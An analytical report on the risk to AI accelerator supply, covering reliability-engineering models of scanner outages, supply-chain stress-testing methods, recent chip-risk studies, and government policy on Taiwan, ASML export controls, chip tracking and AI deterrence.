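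Epoch AI's total doesn't subtract chips that wear out or become uneconomic to run. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about how many. Retirements would matter more in a long halt because nothing would replace the retired chips, but the chips Epoch AI counts as sold before 2024 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the total at the end of 2026. Losing all of them would be equivalent to losing less than a month's output at the current rate. A complete one-year halt would leave the total about 60% below the trend, almost entirely because of the accelerators that didn't get made.

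Accelerators already in use can also do more work over time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Some of that gain probably came from newer chips with faster memory and connections, which would stop arriving if production halted, but some probably came from better software, which companies could keep improving and installing on their existing accelerators.

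## What can reliability methods establish?

The three examples above each assumed a scanner loss and traced its effects. Reliability engineering, the study of how systems fail, also tries to estimate how often losses happen and which combinations of failures stop production. Its methods work well for routine breakdowns among many similar machines, but they are much weaker for rare events that stop a whole site, and they can't give the probability that someone will cause one deliberately.

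### A production line as a block diagram

A reliability block diagram shows a production line as a chain of blocks. Blocks in series must all work, while blocks in parallel can replace each other. The American standards institute NIST also describes a block of n identical units that works as long as at least k of them do, which engineers usually call a k-out-of-n system.

Consider an invented plant that meets its production plan only when every block in the table works.

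| Block | Units needed | Availability of one unit | Availability of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 16 of 20 | 90% | 95.7% |
| Inspection machines | 1 of 2 | 95% | 99.8% |
| Polishing machine | 1 of 1 | 98% | 98.0% |
| Packaging lines | 2 of 3 | 95% | 99.3% |
| Whole plant | All four blocks | | 92.9% |

The last figure is the product of the four above it. The plant falls short of its plan about 7% of the time, or 26 days a year, and a shortage of scanners accounts for more than half of that.

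A block can contain smaller blocks. NASA's *Binomial k out of n successes* gives an example in which a sensor has a 52.55% chance of surviving its missions. A gyroscope needs one of its two sensors, so it has a 77% chance, and a spacecraft that needs two of its four gyroscopes has a 96% chance. The same method works for a scanner. If its light source, mask stage, wafer stage and optics must all work, and each is available 97.4% of the time, the scanner is available 90% of the time (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90).

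Spare parts need a different formula because a part on the shelf doesn't wear out. In a NIST example, a unit lasts 30 months on average and has one spare. The chance that the pair lasts 24 months is 81%, compared with 45% for a unit without a spare. If both units ran from the start and only one was needed, the chance would be 70%.

These results are only as good as the diagram. The analyst must first decide how the blocks connect, and the standard formulas treat failures as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise, as ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability* explains. The diagram also treats each block as either working or failed. With 15 scanners running, the plant could still make about 94% of its planned output, but in the diagram this is the same as a complete stop.

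### How often many scanners are down at once

If each of n scanners is down a share q of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that at least m are down at a random moment is

Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = m to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scanners out of n. With 20 scanners at 90% availability, two are down on average. Five or more are down about 4% of the time, and ten or more about 7 millionths of the time, which is less than four minutes a year.

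| Assumption | Five or more down | Ten or more down |
|---|---|---|
| 90% availability, independent failures | 4.3% | 7 in a million |
| 75% availability, independent failures | 59% | 1.4% |
| As in the first row, but only four repair teams | 6.5% | 320 in a million |

The second row uses the average availability that ASML reported for 2019. The chance that half of the scanners are down rises almost 2,000-fold, so a small error in availability causes a large error in the estimated probability of rare events.

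The third row assumes that each repair takes one team and that a fifth broken scanner has to wait. Availability falls only from 90% to 89.5%, but the chance of losing half the scanners is about 44 times higher. This example still has a formula because the time between failures and the repair time both follow the simplest random pattern. For more realistic cases, SEBoK's *System Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* notes that such queues often make an exact solution impossible, so engineers simulate the system instead.

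### One event that stops the whole site

Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a single event stops all 20 scanners. The share of time the site loses depends on how long each stop lasts.

| Length of the stop | Share of time with all 20 down | Compared with independent failures of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 27 in a million | 4 times |
| 30 days | 820 in a million | 115 times |
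| 97 days, as at Renesas' Naka factory | 2,700 in a million | 370 times |
| 16 months, to replace EUV scanners | 13,300 in a million | 1,900 times |

Any shared stop longer than about six hours outweighs all the independent failures of ten or more scanners. The 1% is invented, but even at 0.1%, a 30-day stop would outweigh them more than tenfold.

More scanners in the same building would hardly help. With 40 scanners instead of 20, the chance that half of them fail independently drops to about 2 in ten billion, but the chance that a shared 30-day stop has halted them all stays at 820 in a million. With a second building that has its own 1% risk of such a stop, the chance that both are stopped at once is about 0.7 in a million. This assumes the two risks are independent, which they wouldn't be if both buildings stood in the same earthquake zone or waited for the same supplier.

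When engineers can't list every shared cause of failure, they often use the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction β of each machine's downtime to causes that stop all the machines together. If each of 20 scanners is down 10% of the time and β is 1%, the model predicts that all 20 will be down together 0.1% of the time. This probably overstates complete stops, since a real fault may reach only some of the machines. But even if a shared fault stops only eight scanners, ordinary breakdowns among the other 12 create a 34% chance that at least ten of the 20 are down.

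Anyone modelling chip supply must also choose whether shocks are shared or independent. In most of their simulations, Kanungo and colleagues apply one random supply shock to all of a company's chip orders, so every order suffers the same shortfall. They find that a strategy they call dispersion, modelled as several separate distributions of supply, can nearly halve the losses from supply volatility. The benefit depends on how independent the sources are. Four equal sources with independent shocks would halve the spread of total supply, but a shock common to all four would leave it unchanged. Kanungo and colleagues also use a normal distribution centred on full supply, which suits moderate shortfalls better than complete stops. If its standard deviation were 25%, supply would fall to zero in about 3 cases out of 100,000.

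### Working backwards from a stoppage

A fault tree starts with the event to avoid, such as the plant missing its production plan, and works back to the failures that could cause it. An "or" gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an "and" gate means all of them must happen.

The tree gives a list of cut sets, which are groups of failures that together stop the plant. A cut set is minimal if the plant would work again after the repair of any one item in it. The invented plant has 15,509 minimal cut sets:

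- the polishing machine alone;
- both inspection machines;
- any two of the three packaging lines, which makes three sets;
- any five of the 20 scanners, which makes 15,504 sets.

A minimal cut set with one item is a single point of failure, so the list shows that the polishing machine is one. However, the list includes only failures that the analyst put in the tree. If all the machines share a power supply, adding it to the tree creates a second cut set with one item, but the method can't reveal this dependency if the analyst doesn't know about it.

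Engineers often estimate the chance of a stop by adding the chances of all the minimal cut sets. This works when failures are rare. Here it gives 18.5%, compared with the true 7.1%, because scanners are down so often that many of the sets occur at the same time.

An ordinary fault tree also does not show how long a failure takes to have an effect. In a tree for HBM supply, the three memory makers would form a cut set of three, and ASML, which supplies all of them, might appear as a cut set of one. Yet a stop at all three memory makers would cut accelerator shipments within about three months, while the loss of ASML might take years to stop any production.

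### How much each machine matters

Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the chance that a system works if a given unit works, minus the chance that it works if that unit has failed. Multiplying this by the share of time the unit is down gives the extra share of time the system would work if the unit never failed.

| Unit in the invented plant | Birnbaum importance | Days a year gained if it never failed |
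|---|---|---|
| The polishing machine | 0.95 | 6.9 |
| One packaging line | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| One scanner | 0.08 | 2.8 |
| One inspection machine | 0.05 | 0.8 |

A single scanner matters little because whether it works affects the plant only when exactly four of the other 19 are down. But if none of the 20 ever failed, the plant would gain 15 days a year, more than any other improvement would add.

The result depends heavily on how busy the plant is. If the plan required 18 scanners instead of 16, each scanner's importance would rise from 0.08 to 0.28.

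Birnbaum importance also doesn't account for how long a repair takes. A polishing machine that its maker can replace in ten weeks could have the same score as a scanner that takes 16 months to replace. An analyst estimating how much output is at risk has to include that time.

### Time to recover and time to survive

The best-known method that does this comes from the car industry. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project with Ford, which had 1,400 direct suppliers at 4,400 sites and up to ten tiers of suppliers behind them. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of the direct suppliers alone would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished.

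The method leaves probability until last. It removes each site from the network in turn, for as long as that site would take to recover, and calculates the smallest loss the company could achieve by using its stock and moving work. In the simplest version, which has one tier of plants, the calculation minimises

Σ (profit per unit × units lost), summed over all products,

under two limits. For each product, production plus lost units must at least equal demand during the outage minus stock. For each plant still running, total production can't exceed its capacity during the outage.

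Suppose a company has two plants, A and B, that can each make 50 chips a week. It sells 50 accelerators a week at a profit of 5 each and 50 phone chips at a profit of 1 each. It holds 100 accelerators and 50 phone chips in stock. Plant A, which makes the accelerators, stops for ten weeks.

| | Plant B can make both chips | Plant B can make only phone chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators lost | 0 | 400 |
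| Phone chips lost | 350 | 0 |
| Profit lost | 350 | 2,000 |
| Time before the first loss | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |

The last row gives the time to survive, assuming the best use of stock and capacity. It differs by only a week between the two columns, while the lost profit differs almost sixfold. Time to survive is therefore a good guide to when losses would start but a poor guide to how large they would be.

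Comparing survival time with recovery time mainly shows where a better estimate of recovery time is worth the effort. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may be too optimistic about how fast they can recover. If a company can survive much longer than a site needs to recover, an error in the estimate hardly matters. If all EUV scanners stopped, accelerator buyers could survive for about 18 weeks, but replacing the machines would take about 16 months. Even if ASML halved that time, the chips would run out first, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact estimate.

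Disruption at 2,773 of the 4,534 Ford sites examined would have caused no loss of production, and disruption at 408 would have caused a very high loss. The size of the loss was not correlated with how much Ford spent at a site. Ford had overlooked some exposures, including a cheap sensor, while monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would hardly have affected it. The published figures are disguised versions of Ford's data, so outsiders can't check them.

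Short survival times are partly a choice. Lean manufacturers keep enough stock to cover routine problems such as icy roads, but don't try to cover fires, floods or earthquakes, according to Michel Baudin's blog (2020).

The method assumes the best possible response, so the real loss is likely to be larger. It is also usually applied to one company at a time, although Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that a failed supplier may leave several customers competing for the same backup. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all rely on TSMC, so each might count the same spare capacity as its own.

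*Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer variant that starts with a given level of disruption at one company and looks for the changes in the network most likely to cause it. The reallocation rule for accelerators can also be applied in reverse. If AI chips get priority, halving their output requires losing 70% of 3 nm capacity when AI's share is 60%, and 57% when it is 86%. Finding the most likely cause of such a loss would require probabilities, which this calculation doesn't use.

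### What seven quiet years show

No fab is publicly known to have lost a large share of its scanners in roughly seven years of volume production with EUV. That record is too short to show that such a loss is very unlikely.

If an event happens at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still give a quiet period at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

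λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43 a year.

Seven years without an event are therefore compatible both with a rate of almost zero and with about one event every two years. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to 1% a year would take about 300 years without an event.

Pooling several fabs doesn't solve the problem. If 20 similar fabs each went seven years without an event, the total is 140 fab-years, and the bound for each fab falls to 0.021 a year. But buyers care about the rate of events across all 20 fabs, and the bound on that is still 20 × 0.021 ≈ 0.43 a year.

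Analysts can add other knowledge, such as how often earthquakes strike or how fires start in similar buildings. The usual tool is Bayesian statistics, which combines a starting estimate (the prior) with the record. For a constant rate, NIST calls the gamma distribution a convenient and popular prior. In one simple form, a starting estimate of 1 event in Y years becomes 1 event in Y + 7 years after seven years without an event. A starting estimate of 1% a year would fall to 0.93%, and one of 20% would fall to 8.3%. The two results still differ by a factor of about nine, so they depend mostly on the starting estimates.

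Seven years without a loss on this scale can still rule out high rates. If such losses happened once a year on average, the chance of going seven years without one would be less than one in a thousand.

### Deliberate and political events

The formula for the upper bound assumes that the rate stays roughly constant and that events don't react to what people do about them. This is a fair approximation for worn-out parts. But export bans, blockades and sabotage are decisions, and the people who make them respond to prices, elections, the other side's defences and what they expect to gain. A decade without them shows that nobody decided to act under that decade's conditions. China's restrictions on rare earth exports came and went with trade negotiations, so counting past restrictions wouldn't give a useful rate for the next ten years.

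Protecting one weak point may also lead a hostile government to target another, whereas a better fire alarm doesn't make fires start elsewhere. A political crisis that stops a fab could also block the delivery of replacement machines, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the chance of both.

Expert judgment and prediction markets can still produce a probability for such events, but that probability is an opinion about people's intentions. A result calculated from it is no more reliable than the opinion.

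Statements of the form "if this is lost, then" avoid the problem because they don't depend on the cause of the loss. If AI chips use 86% of 3 nm capacity and are served first, losing 30% of that capacity cuts AI chip output by 19%, whether the cause is a fire, a strike or a government order. Simchi-Levi and colleagues make the same point about Ford, where the effect of a disruption often depends on its length rather than its cause. The cause does matter when it changes what is lost. An export ban, for instance, can remove the repair service as well as the machines, and the analyst then has to include both losses in the condition.

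Conditional statements are enough for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.05 months of AI output a year and would prevent the whole loss of 4.8 months estimated for the case of 200 scanners at an 86% share. It pays off if the yearly chance of that loss is above

0.05 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 1%.

A company then only has to judge whether the chance is above 1%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. The seven-year record can't settle that, but it is compatible with chances much higher than 1%, so it gives no reason to reject the safeguard.

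### Recent attempts to measure chip supply risk

Several research groups have tried to apply these ideas quantitatively to semiconductors, mostly in 2026. Their models rank concerns, forecast company accounts or compare responses in a simulated supply chain. None estimates the probability of losing a given group of machines.

Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used language models to collect risks and opportunities from public documents of Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, Air Liquide and Siltronic. The results go into a chart that a European industry alliance uses to compare each item's impact with the resources needed to deal with it. The system produced 76,207 items. A different language model checked a sample of 500 and judged 76.0% fully valid and 92.6% at least partly valid.

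Trade restrictions ranked among the top risks for all five companies. This is plausible, but the scoring method favours that result. The group gave geopolitical risks the highest category weight and weighted recent events more heavily than older ones. It also based its likelihood ratings for past events on judgment refined by a language model.

The ranking also had a weak test. One expert per company ranked ten risks chosen from the system's own top 100, with the system's scores in view. The system's ranking of risks had an average correlation of 0.55 with the expert's. With only ten items, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, and four of the five companies fell below that. Nobody measured how many risks the system missed. Neither TSMC nor ASML was among the companies, and a company's filings contain only what it chooses or has to disclose.

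In *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, Hur and Samtani (2026) built a network of 15,186 companies and trained a model to forecast changes in revenue, inventory and profitability one and two quarters ahead. They used data from the 60 quarters of 2010 to 2024 and tested the model on 116 semiconductor companies in the last six. Its average error for revenue one quarter ahead was $174 million, 23.6% less than that of the best competing model, which used each company's history but not the network.

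The network's contribution is less clear. When Hur and Samtani added a simpler network model to that competitor, its error one quarter ahead rose from $228 million to $246 million. Only a network model that treated suppliers and customers differently lowered the error. Two quarters ahead, their own model's lead over the best alternative shrank to 4.4%. They report a single run without significance tests, and they have yet to test the model specifically against real disruptions. The test period includes the Taiwan earthquake of April 2024, but TSMC recovered within days. All 116 companies had to have complete records for all 60 quarters, which excludes any that went bankrupt or were taken over during that time.

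Huang, He and colleagues (2026) introduced CriticalSCM-Bench in *DACRI*. It tests a different skill, which is choosing where to intervene in a simulated disruption so that the loss avoided, minus the cost of acting, is as large as possible. The semiconductor version has ten linked variables, such as production yield and component inventory, and a 21-day horizon. Because the supply chain is simulated, the researchers can rerun each disruption with and without an intervention, which nobody can do with a real fab.

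On the semiconductor version of the benchmark, a machine-learning method avoided a net 4.9% of the loss, compared with 4.7% for a rule that always acted on the same variable and 9.0% for a perfect choice. The method's relative gain over the fixed rule was 5.7%, calculated before rounding. Acting on the variable where the disruption began avoided almost nothing. This suggests that the source of a problem may not be the best place to fix it, but part of the result comes from the benchmark's design, which sharply reduces the effect of acting on a badly disturbed variable.

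The results can't be carried over to real factories. Huang and colleagues drew the cause-and-effect links by hand, and the variables that determine the losses vary about 300 times as much as the calibration data would imply. If the program had to act every time, it would on average do worse than doing nothing. Huang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a tool for comparing methods, not as certification for real use.

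*Semi-Sim*, another simulated chip supply chain, has ten companies in four tiers with about 30 links, according to *ReflectiChain* (2026). The real supply chain is several orders of magnitude larger. In the simulation, a company's risk falls by 10% at each step and rises when a neighbour's risk exceeds 0.3, so a company whose neighbours all stay below that level needs about seven steps to halve its risk. These figures are settings of the simulation, whereas a real fab's recovery depends on the machines it has to replace. The reason for using a simulation, according to *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026), is that real semiconductor supply data are confidential.

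### What firms keep private

Confidentiality limits every method in this section. Chipmakers and their suppliers know most of the missing numbers but have commercial reasons to keep them secret, and some details could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

| Private data | What they would improve |
|---|---|
| Length and cause of each scanner stop | Estimates of how many failures machines share |
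| Number of scanners approved for each layer and mask | The n in a k-out-of-n calculation |
| Spare capacity on each process | The number of machines that must work |
| Stocks of spare parts, mask copies and finished chips | Time to survive |
| Position of unfinished wafers in the production sequence | The date when shipments would start to fall |
| Repair plans and suppliers' delivery promises | Time to recover |
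| Contracts that decide who gets scarce wafers | The share of a loss that falls on AI chips |
| Names of suppliers' own suppliers | Hidden common causes |
| Small stoppages and near misses | The rate of rare events |

Even car makers, which buy on a huge scale, struggle to get some of this information. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that suppliers have long been reluctant to identify their own suppliers to car makers.

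Reliability estimates can depend heavily on how many scanners a fab has approved for each layer. If the fab with 20 scanners had approved only four for a particular layer, two or more of those four would be down 5% of the time, or about 19 days a year, although half of all 20 would almost never be down together. Without the number approved for each layer, outsiders can't tell which case is closer to a real fab.

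## How do governments treat the dependence?

Governments make policy without most of those private numbers, but nobody disputes how concentrated production is. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, said in May 2024 that the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). Most of that production takes place in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

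Some officials want to reduce the concentration of chip production by building fabs at home. Others think it protects Taiwan from war, lets a few countries decide who can make advanced chips, or would help inspectors enforce a treaty on AI. These aims can conflict. For example, a new fab in Arizona makes supply safer but gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan.

### Building fabs at home

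In January 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Taiwan's chipmaking "the single biggest point of single failure" in the world economy. Tripp Mickle of the New York Times describes how two administrations have tried to move some of that production elsewhere in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered about $50 billion in subsidies. Companies quickly promised new factories in response, but finding buyers for the chips was harder. American-made chips cost over 25% more, and the ones TSMC made in the US were a generation behind those it made in Taiwan. Intel and Samsung had no customer commitments for their new plants, and the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion. In 2025 the Trump administration took a 10% stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion the company was due under the act.

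President Trump prefers tariffs to subsidies. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has charged 25% on imports of a few advanced chips, but it exempts chips for American data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of AI load, so the tariff barely affects the largest buyers of accelerators (Mondaq, *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*). A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says a broad tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The government had not announced that tariff by 26 November.

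The threat has already brought investment. In January, Taiwan agreed to $250 billion of direct investment in the United States and at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, and its chipmakers will get preferential tariffs based on how much capacity they build there, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

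The best objection to these efforts is that they barely change the world's dependence. The industry association SEMI expects the United States to spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and raise its capacity by 50%. Its share of world production would still be only about 10%, as in 2020, because other countries are building too. Nikkei Asia's *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push* reports that ASML's Christophe Fouquet also doubted in 2024 that Western fabs would shift the balance away from Asia.

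Cost is a weaker objection for accelerators than for most chips. A gigawatt of Rubin systems uses 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. At $20,000 a wafer, a 25% premium would add $275 million, about half a percent of the data centre's $50 billion cost. Tariffs, however, raise prices for every buyer. The Washington think tank ITIF warns in *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) that they may push American companies towards older chips.

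Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks chip buyers won't pay to insure against a war that may never happen. He expects them to support Samsung or Intel anyway, because TSMC's cautious investment is costing them revenue now. Production would spread geographically as a side effect. But he concedes that switching manufacturers is slow and risky.

The European Union makes less than 10% of the world's chips. Its 2023 Chips Act aimed for 20% by 2030, which critics thought unlikely, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a successor, which Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate. The first act concentrated too much on giant factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026).

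The EU estimates that it needs €120 billion of public and private investment by 2035, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and reported in Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*. The article also reports that a €30 billion fab for 3 nm and AI chips was under review. The €120 billion works out to about €13 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what TSMC alone planned to invest in 2026. The EU would have to confirm funding for the years after 2028 in its next budget.

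The Commission's preferred plan also includes collecting supply-chain intelligence, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). Requiring companies to disclose their stocks and suppliers could fill some gaps in reliability estimates at far less cost than building a fab.

### Does the concentration protect Taiwan?

China needs Taiwan's chips too, so a war would hurt its own economy. A confidential report that McKinsey wrote for the American chip industry in 2022 estimated that losing them would cut China's output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion, and America's by 11%, or $2.5 trillion. Some people conclude that chipmaking protects Taiwan from attack. Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first, which preserves this dependence.

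Thompson wants to strengthen the shield by letting China buy Nvidia chips and letting Chinese companies order from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. He argues that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China would gain by putting TSMC out of action. In his view, controls on chip exports therefore weaken the shield, because they leave China with less to lose.

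The main objection is that leaders may accept economic damage for political ends. In 2021, White House officials warned chip executives about Taiwan, but the executives doubted that Xi Jinping would harm his own economy. A few months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told them to reconsider. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, regards control of Taiwan as central to Xi's legitimacy. It also thinks China would rather wear Taiwan down than fight, and fear of destroying fabs wouldn't deter China from wearing it down.

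The shield could also protect Taiwan because the United States has a strong economic interest in defending the source of its chips. Lutnick wants to move 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to America, which would weaken that interest. Taiwan has still agreed to help finance the move, probably because it also needs low tariffs and American goodwill.

### What a blockade would stop

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD. Liquefied natural gas supplies almost half of its electricity and coal another 30%.

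Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, each simulating 20 weeks. The scenarios ranged from coast guard inspections of ships to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases. In the games, electricity could fall to 20% of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). The researchers did not estimate how likely this is. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that a blockade would be neither cheap nor low-risk for China, because it could escalate into a large war.

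A blockade would hit accelerator buyers sooner than a scanner stoppage alone. If only the scanners stopped, new accelerators would keep shipping for about 14 weeks. If the power failed, packaging would stop too, and a strict blockade could keep finished chips on the island. Buyers would then depend on stock held elsewhere, which might last about four weeks.

A 20-week halt would reduce output by about 15 million H100-equivalents, at a late-2026 rate of roughly 10 million a quarter. If the outage ruined the unfinished wafers, the fabs would need another 26 weeks after power returned before new accelerators shipped.

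Taiwan's fabs also need foreign parts and engineers. According to the Taipei Times, people who spoke to Bloomberg in 2024 said EUV scanners quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how many weeks that would take. For Chinese fabs with DUV scanners, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months before yields degrade without ASML's maintenance. EUV scanners are more complex and would probably degrade sooner. ASML lets some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves, which would help until spare parts ran out. In most blockades, Taiwan would probably run short of electricity before it ran short of scanner maintenance.

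The 2022 industry report found that many large American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. That is longer than the four weeks estimated here for accelerators, probably because the report covers all kinds of chips. The report is confidential, so outsiders can't check it. Bloomberg Economics has estimated that a conflict over Taiwan would cost the world more than $10 trillion, but that estimate isn't specific to AI either.

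### The report that ASML could disable its scanners

On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. According to the sources, ASML had told Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely, and the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. Bloomberg Law has the opening paragraphs under the title *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), and the Taipei Times reprinted a longer version.

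ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment on this, and three American government bodies did not reply. Two days later, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report. "It can be done," he said, explaining that any machine connected to the internet can be stopped remotely, according to Bloomberg. He did not confirm that ASML and TSMC had any such arrangement.

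Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, earlier told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. The fabs' need for imported parts and service could explain his remark just as well as a remote switch could, and he didn't mention a switch.

If ASML can disable the scanners, it could stop an invader from using them, but this would not preserve any output for TSMC's customers. The ability would strengthen deterrence only if China wanted Taiwan partly for its fabs. If China's reasons are mainly political, as FDD argues, the prospect of disabled scanners would have little effect on its decision.

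### Export controls on machines

ASML's near-monopoly gives the Netherlands, and through it the United States, control over who can make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government blocks EUV sales to China, has required licences for the better DUV machines since 2023, and in September 2024 extended the requirement to two older immersion models that the United States had already restricted, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

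The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would go further. It would cover all immersion DUV scanners and require allies to adopt matching controls within 150 days. If they didn't, the United States could impose its own limits on their companies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told his parliament in June that the bill could also require licences to service machines already in China, and that officials would normally refuse those licences. More than 300 ASML systems operate there, according to IO+.

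The Dutch government opposes the bill. Sjoerdsma argues that each country should write its own export laws, and that EU rules require officials to judge each application on its merits. He made the case in person to Lutnick and members of Congress on 23 June, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. The government still opposed the bill in November.

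China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. ASML could also face retaliation, since a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign companies that help enforce other countries' extraterritorial laws.

The strongest objection to tighter controls is that they give China more reason to replace ASML. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion. A sales ban would therefore take years to limit their growth. A servicing ban would affect them sooner but would also add to China's incentive to replace ASML. Critics also find it inconsistent to restrict equipment while Nvidia sells advanced chips to China. But Thompson recommends this combination because it keeps China dependent on foreign chips and unable to make its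 own.

Export controls also need enforcement. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that American officials were worried that China might have EUV technology despite the export ban. Sjoerdsma (2026) replied in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that Dutch authorities act when they have grounds to, and that they currently had none. He declined to say what Washington had shared with him.

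### Counting chips under an agreement

Some researchers see concentration as an opportunity for arms control. In a 2023 paper on verifying limits on large AI training runs, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should record some of what they compute, so that inspectors could check a sample of the chips. States would also have to track chips from the fab onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Tracking is much easier when one company makes most of the processors and three companies make the memory. Building fabs abroad hardly changes this if TSMC owns them.

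A tracking system that started at the end of 2026 would miss the chips already sold, which total 49 million H100-equivalents on the trend estimated from Epoch AI's data. Those chips would make up 40% of all the computing power sold up to the end of 2027 and 16% of the total up to the end of 2028. Inspectors would have to find them or wait for them to wear out.

A treaty that counted only TSMC's output would miss China's own accelerators, so China would have to open its fabs to inspection too.

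A chip's location doesn't show who uses it. IO+ reports that the US Commerce Department recently closed a loophole that had let restricted countries use AI chips in data centres abroad.

### Deterring rival AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states already deter one another from racing for AI dominance. Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project first, and that each state would expect this and hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

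The argument depends on how long a disabled project would take to recover, which depends on how quickly its owner could replace lost chips. A project with one million H100-equivalents would use about 2% of the computing power sold by the end of 2026, or nine days of world output at the late-2026 rate. A rich state with access to TSMC could also move chips from other work. A state cut off by export controls would recover more slowly, so the same threat would deter it more. Better software also weakens the threat, because a project that lost some of its chips could do more with the rest.

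Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to make AI chips at home, in case it loses access to Taiwan. More domestic fabs would help an American project recover faster, which would weaken the deterrent against the United States.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation replied in 2025 that the nuclear analogy is weak. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack, whereas here it threatens to act before a rival has attacked anyone, based on a guess about what the rival's technology will do. The rival might treat the loss of its project as the start of a war. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance.

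Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. That fairly answers the demand for certainty, but it doesn't address the worry about escalation. The threat would be most credible against projects that depend on huge numbers of scarce chips, because large data centres are easier to observe than better algorithms. A sudden improvement in efficiency would make the threat less reliable.

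### What protective measures buy

| Measure | What it buys | Public cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs in other regions | Output that continues when one region stops | $265 billion for TSMC's American plans; €30 billion for a possible European 3 nm fab | Over four years for TSMC's first Arizona fab |
| Spare parts and service staff nearby | More months of work from existing scanners if ASML's support stops | No separate figure | No public figure |
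| Stocks of finished accelerators | A week of normal shipments for each week of stock | About $1 billion a week for Nvidia in late 2025, at production cost | As long as it takes to set the chips aside |
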